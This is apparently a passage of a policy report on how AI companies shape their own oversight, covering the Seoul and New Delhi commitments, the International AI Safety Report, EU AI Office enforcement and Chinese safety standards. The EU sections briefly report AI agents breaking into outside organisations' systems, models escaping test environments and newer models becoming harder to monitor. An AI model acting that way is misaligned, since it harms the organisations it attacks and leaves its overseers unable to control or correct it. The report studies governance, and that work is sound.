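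The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times. It qualifies the duties to assess risks during training, to consider test results, to consult the home government about thresholds, and to share confidential details with that government. A company could decide that none of these was appropriate and still claim to have complied with the text.

The strictest promise is not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high, but each company sets its own thresholds for those risks. A developer with high thresholds can therefore release a model that a more cautious rival would have to withhold. Companies may also revise their approach later if they explain the change publicly.

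*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the agreement close to the best possible short of every company adopting one specific policy. But the post noted that the agreement did not settle where the thresholds should be or whether a company's safeguards were good enough, and that it unfortunately did not address the risks of models that companies use only internally.

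The duty to assess risks "before and during training" is similarly vague. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) tries to make it more specific. Its list of details worth sharing includes the location of the computers, the security measures, and how many weeks evaluators will have for their tests, none of which the Seoul text requires.

Governments planned to narrow the companies' discretion. On the last day of the summit, 27 countries and the EU set a goal of developing shared risk thresholds before the French summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. China was not one of the 27.

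### Two companies' thresholds

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the frameworks that developers later wrote. Google DeepMind's uses "critical capability levels". For misuse, these describe in words how far a model could help someone do serious harm ("uplift") or carry out the harmful steps by itself. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company must either have a plan to reduce the risk or suspend deployment until it has dealt with the risk. Meta bases its thresholds on how far a model would uniquely enable someone to cause the harm.

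Suppose a new model would help an amateur make a known toxin, but a rival's free model already gives the same help. The new model could cross the threshold on an uplift test, because the amateur would do much better with it than with a textbook. It might not cross the threshold on Meta's test, because the same help is available elsewhere. Meta's approach makes some sense for a single release, since withholding the model would not keep the recipe from anyone. But if every developer reasoned this way, the first to release a dangerous capability would make it easier for all the others to justify releasing it too.

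Both approaches are compatible with the Seoul text, which lets companies base thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors.

The duty to explain how a company chose its thresholds is less flexible and easier for an outsider to check. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds. Google DeepMind wrote that it identified its thresholds through "ongoing analysis" of each type of risk, but gave few details.

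The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' joint body, also described thresholds less strictly than the Seoul text does. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a threshold marks the point at which a risk warrants "deeper inspection" and, in some cases, stronger safeguards. Under the Seoul text, a company that reaches a threshold has to reduce the risk or hold the model back. A framework could use the first kind of threshold as an early warning for the second, but a framework with only the early warning would not meet the Seoul commitment.

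### Paris and New Delhi

The deadline for the frameworks was the French summit, held in Paris in February 2025. A few days before it, the British government added signatories to its list. METR counted four additional companies, for a total of 20. In March it found only 12 published policies, so at least eight signatories had missed the deadline. Governments had also hoped to bring shared thresholds to Paris, but these did not appear.

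Some policymakers later saw Paris as the start of the summits' shift from governance to commerce, according to Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 went further in that direction, and some attendees thought it felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting. India's technology minister said afterwards that he expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years.

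The Indian government also announced a new set of voluntary promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India’s AI trajectory from consensus to capability* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the participants, along with four Indian developers: Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. They made two promises:

- to publish anonymous, aggregated findings on how people use their AI systems, so that policymakers can study the effects on jobs and productivity
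- to improve the testing of their systems in underrepresented languages and cultures, especially in the Global South

Usage data could fill one gap in what governments know, but the companies will do the analysis and choose which findings to publish. For example, a labour ministry could learn that many people use a chatbot for accounting but be unable to check how the company defined accounting.

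Neither promise deals with severe risks. TIME found that the commitments did not overtly mention the earlier summits' efforts to coordinate government action on AI risks. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control with more urgency than ever, but that none of this reached the official outcome.

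Eighty-eight countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, also adopted a non-binding declaration. The version from India's Ministry of External Affairs takes note of voluntary networks for AI in science and for sharing good practice. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, was pleased that companies had made any promises and hoped this would lead to binding international agreements. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI", and binding agreements look unlikely while that remains the American position.

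### Whether companies kept their promises

In a study released in August 2025, Wang and colleagues assessed how well the 16 White House signatories had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company ran outside tests of its models. A company scored a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on about 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

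The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date, so it had the least time.

The companies scored lowest on securing model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none of the other five met all three indicators. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The lower figure matches the individual scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two indicators each, so Google and Amazon can have met only one each, which makes eight points out of a possible 48, or 17%.

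The results on information sharing say most about how far governments can rely on what companies tell them:

| Indicator | Companies that met it |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 100% |
| Shares information with other companies | 56% |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 44% |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 12.5% |

Every company met the first indicator by belonging to NIST's consortium. But the researchers found no evidence that companies used the consortium to give the government non-public information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the last indicator, through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

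A company may have scored low only because it did not disclose what it had done. Most of the commitments did not require signatories to publish anything, and developers have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft in detail. Some high scores are also unreliable: the average for labelling AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models received the points automatically.

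The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. They may have been more careful, but Wang and colleagues also found that the first seven signatories scored higher than those that joined later, and suggested that the commitments suited the first group's existing business practices. If so, the scores partly reflect how closely the commitments matched what the leading developers were already doing, and the study cannot show how much any company changed its behaviour.

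Later assessments of the Seoul commitments have been less detailed. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six ways of governing AI, including the EU AI Act, UK AISI and the developers' voluntary commitments. He judged the voluntary commitments the weakest design but included them because they govern the most capable models in practice. Rost did all the rating himself and accepts that another analyst could rate borderline cases differently.

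### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The governments at Bletchley Park also wanted a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal to lead the work. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025 and the next in February 2026. UK AISI provides the secretariat, now together with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The British government has agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries find a permanent home for the report.

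Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe how the text comes together:

1. A team of writers drafts the chapters, and outside specialists review the early versions.
2. The team combines the chapters into one draft. An advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations reviews it, as do a group of senior academics and representatives of companies and civil society.
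3. The writers and the chair consider the comments and use those they think appropriate.

Nobody outside the team can veto the report's content. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*, which set the rules for the first report, gave the chair, Bengio, final decision-making authority, with the panel advising him. The 2026 edition gives him "ultimate responsibility" and the writing team full discretion over the content. If OpenAI disputes a sentence about its models, it has to persuade the writers or, in the end, Bengio, and governments have to do the same. The report may not recommend policies, so companies and governments have no official recommendations to dispute.

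The 2026 edition's list of contributors shows few direct ties to companies among those who wrote it:

| Group | Number | Company ties in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | None |
| Writers | 33 | None works for an AI developer |
| Senior advisers | 24 | None works for an AI developer |
| Industry reviewers | 18 organisations | All, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft |
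| Civil society reviewers | 30 organisations | One, NASSCOM, is the trade body of India's technology industry |

Nine of the 18 industry reviewers were among the first companies to sign the Seoul commitments. The edition also thanks dozens of informal reviewers without naming their employers. These reviewers include Allan Dafoe and James Manyika, who both co-wrote Google DeepMind papers that the report cites.

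The list gives people's current posts, so it would not show that a writer used to work for a developer or hoped to join one. Governments can also nominate company staff to the advisory panel. Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano of Sony for the 2025 edition (Bengio 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). Still, companies have much less control over the report than over their own safety frameworks, because they comment on a text that other people write.

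### Evidence from the developers

Companies have more influence over the report's evidence. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 1,451 references in the 2026 edition. Of the 87 references numbered 100 to 186, 24 (28%) have an asterisk, which apparently marks work from AI companies. At least half of the 24 list a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or DeepSeek as author or publisher. Some company research is probably unmarked, because two papers in *Nature* on medical diagnosis, both mainly by Google researchers, have no asterisk.

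These 87 references are 6% of the total, and they mostly concern what models can do and how researchers test them. Company papers may be rarer among the sources on jobs or law, so 28% is at best a rough guide to the full list. Readers can still tell from the asterisks which claims depend on a developer's own account.

Some of the main findings also rest on what companies chose to disclose. The evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks includes security analyses by AI companies. The finding that models might help novices make biological weapons draws on several developers' decisions in 2025 to add safeguards after their tests could not rule out this danger. In both cases the developers hold the underlying records, and Bengio's team can assess only what those companies have published.

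A developer's warning about its own model is usually more credible than a reassurance, but it also advertises how powerful the model is. The cyberattack reports have a different weakness, because they include only the misuse a company detects. A company could report few cases either because few criminals use its models or because it rarely catches them.

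## Provider self-assessment and industry input in EU supervision

The International AI Safety Report was prepared without the power to demand unpublished records. The EU AI Office has that power, but under the AI Act it still relies first on the company that makes a general-purpose model (the "provider") to test the model, judge its risks and report the results. The Office then checks that work.

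### From self-assessment to fines

The strictest duties apply to models that pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from causes such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or a loss of human control. A company must notify the European Commission when it knows it is developing such a model. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), although the Commission is reviewing that threshold.

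Only the company can count these operations exactly. A common estimate multiplies the number of learned values in a model by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data, and then by six. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion learned values on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just under the threshold, while 17 trillion tokens would put it just over. The leading developers' models are far above the threshold, so the count matters mainly for smaller companies.

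The provider then evaluates its model and writes two documents. The Safety and Security Framework explains how the provider handles severe risks in general, much as the Seoul frameworks do, and the Model Report applies that framework to one model. According to the European Commission, providers send both documents and any reports of serious incidents to the Office through a secure platform. They don't have to wait for the Office's approval before they release a model.

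If the Office has doubts, it usually begins by talking to the company. Its "first tool of choice" is what it calls technical compliance dialogues, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, and it may use its formal powers when these are not enough. The Office relies on the company at every step:

| Step | What the Office learns or does | Where it relies on the company |
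|---|---|---|
| Notification | Learns that a model may pose systemic risk | The company measures its own computing power |
| Framework and Model Report | Reads the company's methods and results | The company runs most of the tests and sets the level of risk it will accept |
| Incident report | Learns that something went wrong | The company has to notice the incident and judge it serious |
| Information request (Article 91) | Demands documents and answers | The company finds the records and writes the answers |
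| Evaluation (Article 92) | Tests the model itself or through outside experts | The company supplies working access |
| Measures (Article 93) | Orders changes, restrictions, withdrawal or recall | The company may propose the remedy, and has to carry it out |
| Fine (Article 101) | Punishes a breach | Much of the evidence comes from the earlier steps |

The European Commission's *Article 91* allows information requests to cover documents "drawn up by the provider" and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Office can therefore ask about things the company has not written up. Each request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Those fines give companies a reason to be honest that is missing from Crawford and Sobel's model, where a false message carries no penalty. But the threat works only if the Office can detect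 false answers, and the company often holds the only records.

Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that a company facing an order under Article 93 can offer commitments instead. The Commission can make these binding and close the matter, as it does in competition cases. This may fix a problem quickly, but it also lets the company propose its own remedy.

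Sources disagree about the maximum fine for refusing to answer. Christoph gives 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million. A law firm's note on Mondaq gives 3% or €15 million, the same as for other breaches by model providers, and attributes the lower figure to a separate article on AI systems. The wording of Article 101 supports the higher figure.

In November 2026, three policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, said in a letter to EU leaders that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

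### Drafting the Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties of model providers in general terms. A voluntary Code of Practice turns them into specific steps. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk.

Independent experts, rather than companies, wrote the code. In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, to lead four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered systemic risk. Nearly 1,000 participants could attend plenary meetings and comment on drafts. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025.

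The chairs also met the model providers in separate workshops. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that these workshops gave large technology companies privileged access, while civil society groups had far less opportunity to speak. The Commission had justified the workshops in advance by saying that providers were the code's main addressees, and it promised to share minutes with all participants.

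Providers know which tests are feasible, which is a good reason to consult them but a weaker reason to do so without anyone present who might contradict them. Critics can use the minutes to respond to a company's claim, but only after the chairs have heard it unopposed.

In July 2025 more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral AI, complained about the burden and asked the Commission to pause the Act's main obligations for two years. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. The EU later postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but kept the August 2026 start for enforcement against general-purpose models. The chairs had tried to limit the burden from the first draft onwards. Their principles called for measures proportionate to the risk and the provider's size, simpler options for small firms, and exemptions for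 open-source models (European Commission, 2024).

The rules on outside testing became more specific during drafting. Under the first draft, companies were expected to enable independent expert assessment but had wide discretion over when and how. The final code requires qualified outsiders to evaluate a model with systemic risk, unless the model is no riskier than a comparable one that has already been assessed, or the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The company makes the initial judgement about whether either exception applies. The second exception will matter more if evaluators remain scarce.

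### Who signed

The code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

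Meta and xAI must still obey the Act, but they have to find another way to show that they meet the obligations covered by the parts of the code they did not sign. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in November 2026 that the Act obliges companies to have external experts test very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). However, Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation, including adversarial testing, without specifying who must do it. The firm requirement to use outside testers is in the code, so Meta could argue that tests by its own staff are enough.

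In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust. Christoph writes that companies that haven't signed can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. This is a sensible incentive to sign, but a signature is a weak guide to where the risks are. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the full code before their agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

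### How many people do the checking

Counts of the AI Office's staff differ partly because they cover different units. Some months before the enforcement powers took effect, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, most of the unit had technical backgrounds. In late July 2026, a Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models.

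These figures are close and suggest that 36 to just over 40 people worked on the safety of frontier models that summer. UK AISI has more than twice as many technical staff.

On 31 July AP reported that the EU was expanding the Office by 38 people. Soares had reported a day earlier that these posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget, so the Office probably began enforcement without most of them. If it fills them all, it will have about 183 staff.

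Outside experts and contractors can make up for some of the shortage. According to the European Commission, the Office has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including the evaluation of agents. However, Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Some of these few also work with the developers and depend on them for access.

### The Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum

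On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed two advisory bodies: a Scientific Panel of 60 experts and an Advisory Forum with seats for industry (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

The panel advises on systemic risks, which models count as posing them, and how to evaluate those models. Members serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms. According to the European Commission, most are academics, while others work for public bodies, independent research organisations or civil society groups. The Act requires members to be independent of AI providers. They sign declarations of confidentiality and commitment, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest.

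These rules deal well with current financial ties but cannot remove every connection to the industry, and a panel with no such connections would know much less. The members include former OpenAI employees and founders of testing organisations that need developers' cooperation. At least four members, including Yoshua Bengio, also helped lead the drafting of the Code of Practice. They know the text unusually well but may be slower than newcomers to notice its faults.

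The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk. An alert allows the Office to evaluate a model even if the provider has answered every question. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider, if the panel gives good reasons. Both powers make the Office less reliant on the provider, because panel members may spot a danger through their own research. Neither the panel nor the Commission had announced an alert by early December 2026. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of their models, and whether newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

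By August the Office had also appointed Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford to its vacant post of lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission also lists Abate as a panel member, which makes the panel slightly less separate from the Office it advises.

Industry is formally represented in the Advisory Forum, alongside academics and civil society groups. EU agencies and standards bodies have permanent seats. At its second meeting, on 16 November, the forum elected two co-chairs, one from the Portuguese company Starkdata for commercial interests and one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe for non-commercial interests. The forum advises on standards and on problems in applying the Act, so companies can use it to argue that a rule is impractical. It has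 no power to issue qualified alerts.

The Office can also hear from people other than the provider. Company staff can report suspected violations securely through a whistleblower tool. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that firms that build products on a general-purpose model can lodge complaints about its provider. These firms can tell the Office that a model's documentation doesn't match how the model behaves in practice, but they won't know what happened during training, as an employee might.

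### The first formal requests

Until August 2026 the Office had to rely on providers' voluntary cooperation, which was sometimes limited. In March an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information, according to Bertuzzi (2026).

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The note on Mondaq gives 29 August, but this cannot be right, because Virkkunen said on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A Commission spokesman confirmed the requests to MLex the same day. The later date may come from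 an announcement, since Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) describes 29 August as the day Virkkunen confirmed the requests.

There were two sets of requests. The first went to some developers of the most advanced models, which the Commission did not name. It covered four subjects:

- how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators
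- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor a model's use after release

The second set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or not answered informal questions. Many others had published only sketchy summaries, according to Euractiv.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider received the first set, because the Office had already been in close dialogue with some of them. A company that cooperates informally may therefore avoid a formal request. That saves both sides work, but a misleading informal answer may not carry the same risk of a fine.

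Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The word "simple" may matter, because for certain AI systems that the Office supervises, a company can ignore a simple request without breaking the law, as the Mondaq note explains. Article 91, which covers models, obliges the provider to supply the information, but in Euractiv's account a company that doesn't answer first receives another request and risks a fine only if it ignores that one too. Every company replied, so what happens when a company ignores a letter was not tested. In November the Office was still analysing the answers.

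### Questions about the incidents

Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their agents' attacks on outside organisations before making the attacks public (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, The Indian Express). The reporting system worked as intended in that case.

On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to an account of Euronews' reporting in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). It is unclear whether this was a new request. Virkkunen said it covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as the August letters. A month later, she mentioned only the August round and one on 6 November.

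The Office sent its November questions only to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor.

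Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes seemed unaware of what their own agents were doing. Although fines can punish a company for hiding an incident, they cannot make it report one it hasn't noticed, so the Office would need evidence from other sources, such as the organisation that an agent attacked.

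The Act may not cover all of these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A Commission official argued that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

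That reading would cover the worst accidents, but the Office could act only after the harm had begun. It could also be challenged in court, because an escaped prototype is not obviously a product that a company has placed on the market. The case for earlier supervision is stronger where the Act imposes duties before release, such as the duty to notify the Commission of a model still in development.

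By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any evaluation of a model under Article 92, any order to a company under Article 93, or any fine on a model provider. In November Virkkunen spoke of opening investigations as a possible later step, although some news reports called the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic an investigation.

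## Industry-led standards and commitments in China

Chinese officials have more power over AI companies than the EU AI Office does, but they still need the companies' technical knowledge. Companies supply much of it by helping to write voluntary commitments and technical standards in alliances and committees that government bodies run. Some of this work later becomes part of compulsory rules.

### The bodies and their ties to the state

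| Body | What it does | Tie to the state |
|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Studies AI policy and evaluates models | A think tank under the industry ministry |
| Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance | Brings companies together and issues their joint pledges | The ministry guides it, and CAICT runs its secretariat |
| TC260 | Prepares national cybersecurity standards, including those for AI | A committee of the Standardization Administration of China |
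| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Represents China abroad and advises the government | Has government backing, but the exact relationship is unclear |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Does AI research and evaluates models | State-backed |

The same people appear in several of these bodies. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the Alliance's secretary general. His colleague Wei Kai is among the leaders CnAISDA features on its website. Wei also co-led a November 2025 World Internet Conference report on AI standards, which had contributors from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek and SenseTime.

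CnAISDA is China's counterpart to UK AISI, but it works very differently. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions, which spared the government from choosing among them. It was launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris summit. As of October 2025, it had no dedicated staff or budget. It does not test models itself, but three of its members do: CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first.

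Companies also write norms in working groups on narrower topics. Zhipu AI, Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance belong to one on security and data sharing between AI agents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025).

### The Alliance's commitments

In December 2024, 17 companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu, the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile, and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. Moonshot AI, which later made Kimi K3, did not sign.

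The companies made six promises:

1. Set up a safety team with a named leader, and manage risks throughout a model's development and use.
2. Test models before releasing or updating them.
3. Protect training data and users' data.
4. Secure the hardware and software that run their AI systems.
5. Tell the public about models' abilities, limits and risks.
6. Research the risks of new applications, such as agents and robots.

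Pledges like this one can lead to law in China, even though the text calls it "industry self-regulation". *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) gives an earlier example from 2019 and 2020, when Alliance working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and wrote a joint pledge, which became the basis for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that helps write a pledge may therefore be helping to write future regulation.

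In July 2025 CAICT and other members of the association presented an expanded version, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It added a seventh promise, on international cooperation, and a duty to assess and prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk settings. The 2024 version had called for companies to study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, but the 2025 version mentions only misuse by people and no longer refers explicitly to systems that escape control.

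There is little public evidence that anyone has checked whether companies keep these promises. CAICT said in July 2025 that it would work with the signatories on disclosure, testing and verification. In October, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reported that DeepSeek was absent from the second round of commitments. A reader commented on the article that the second round was only a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek and others had already disclosed how they were carrying out the first.

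The text CAICT published in July names no companies, so DeepSeek's absence may mean little. Either way, the disclosures came from the companies themselves.

### How the text compares with Seoul

The Chinese commitments resemble those that companies signed at the Seoul summit seven months earlier, sometimes word for word. Singer thinks Seoul directly inspired them. The two texts differ most on what a company must do when a model is too dangerous:

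| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", during training, and consider outsiders' test results | Have dedicated experts attack models before each release or update |
| Thresholds | Define when a severe risk becomes intolerable, and explain the choice | Define "realistic" risk baselines |
| Risk above the threshold | Hold the model back if safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough | Have a process for reducing risks |
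| Disclosure | Publish a safety framework and report on how the company is carrying it out | Disclose safety practices and each model's abilities, limits and risks |

The Chinese text is firmer on testing in one respect, because it covers every update and does not say "as appropriate". However, it asks companies to focus on general reasoning and on performance in fields such as health care, finance and law. A company could test a model thoroughly for bad legal advice without checking whether the model helps people make weapons. The text also doesn't mention outside testers.

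The threshold clause is much weaker. The text doesn't specify whether a "baseline" is a minimum standard for safeguards or a limit on danger, and it doesn't require a company to withhold a model that breaches it. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government was trying to show that it welcomed AI after an earlier crackdown on technology firms.

Under the Chinese text, a company can disclose risks to the public through a service agreement. Few users read these agreements, and they are harder to compare across companies than Seoul safety frameworks. The Chinese text covers data and infrastructure security more fully, and it includes "appropriate" safeguards for the release of open-source models, where Chinese developers are especially strong.

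Three companies have signed both texts: Zhipu, which signed at Seoul, and 01.AI and MiniMax, which joined around the time of the Paris summit. According to Elmgren and colleagues, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments as of October 2025. Lack of interest may not be why other Chinese firms stayed away. The organisers had approached several before the summit, and companies could make similar promises by signing the domestic text.

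### How companies help to write a standard

Technical standards have more direct effects than the pledges. The main one for chatbots and similar services is GB/T 45654, on the basic safety of generative AI, which the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets out in full. It took more than a year to prepare:

- **February 2024:** TC260 published a technical document on which the drafters based the standard.
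- **May 2024:** A draft of the standard appeared.
- **April 2025:** The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration issued the final text.
- **November 2025:** The standard took effect.

TC260 proposed and administers the standard, but 23 of the 41 organisations that drafted it are companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud, Ant, iFlytek, 01.AI and MiniMax. The others are universities, research institutes and public bodies, including a police ministry research institute. Eleven of the 17 companies that signed the Alliance's commitments helped draft it, directly or through a related company. Tencent, Zhipu and ByteDance are not listed as drafters.

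The standard also names the individual drafters, but not their employers or the clauses they wrote, so outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek shaped the test its own models have to pass or was listed without contributing much. The first six organisations listed are all public bodies, universities or laboratories, which may mean that companies had a secondary role.

### A test that the company sets and marks

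The "T" in GB/T means that the standard is a recommendation. In practice companies have a strong reason to follow it, because it supports the filing system for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Providers of such services have to assess their safety and file them with the authorities. The standard describes how to run the assessment:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
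|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

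The main text requires the 90% mark, while the other marks come from an appendix of reference methods. The main text also bars a company from using a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy".

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. None of the 31 explicitly covers help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or a loss of human control, although the broad items on national security and illegal content could cover some cases.

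Because of the last test in the table, a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything. The test's questions must cover subjects including China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model that avoids all political topics would fail.

The standard sets the size and coverage of each question bank, but the company writes the questions. The main bank needs at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 on each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can choose which risks the remaining 870 cover.

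Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 each on terrorism, separatism and ethnic hatred. A model that answered all 150 unacceptably and the rest acceptably would score about 92.5% and pass. The refusal test is stricter. If a bank of 500 had 20 questions on each of those subjects, a model that refused every question except those 60 would score about 88% and fail. If it failed on only one subject, it would score about 96% and usually pass.

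A company could also choose easy questions or judge doubtful answers generously. Regulators and outside evaluators can use the same standard as a reference, so they could repeat the tests with harder questions. The threat of a retest gives companies some reason to be honest, as long as officials retest often enough.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which covers the risks missing from the standard more fully. According to Elmgren and colleagues, it sets out a detailed process for monitoring and managing risks from frontier models. The two organisations also used it to analyse Chinese and foreign models.

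Chinese evaluators had previously done little work on whether models deceive people strategically or could help spread chemical and biological weapons. The laboratory's methods were close to British and American ones, and it used Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. This suggests some of the expertise the Chinese government needs can come from public laboratories abroad as well as from companies at home.

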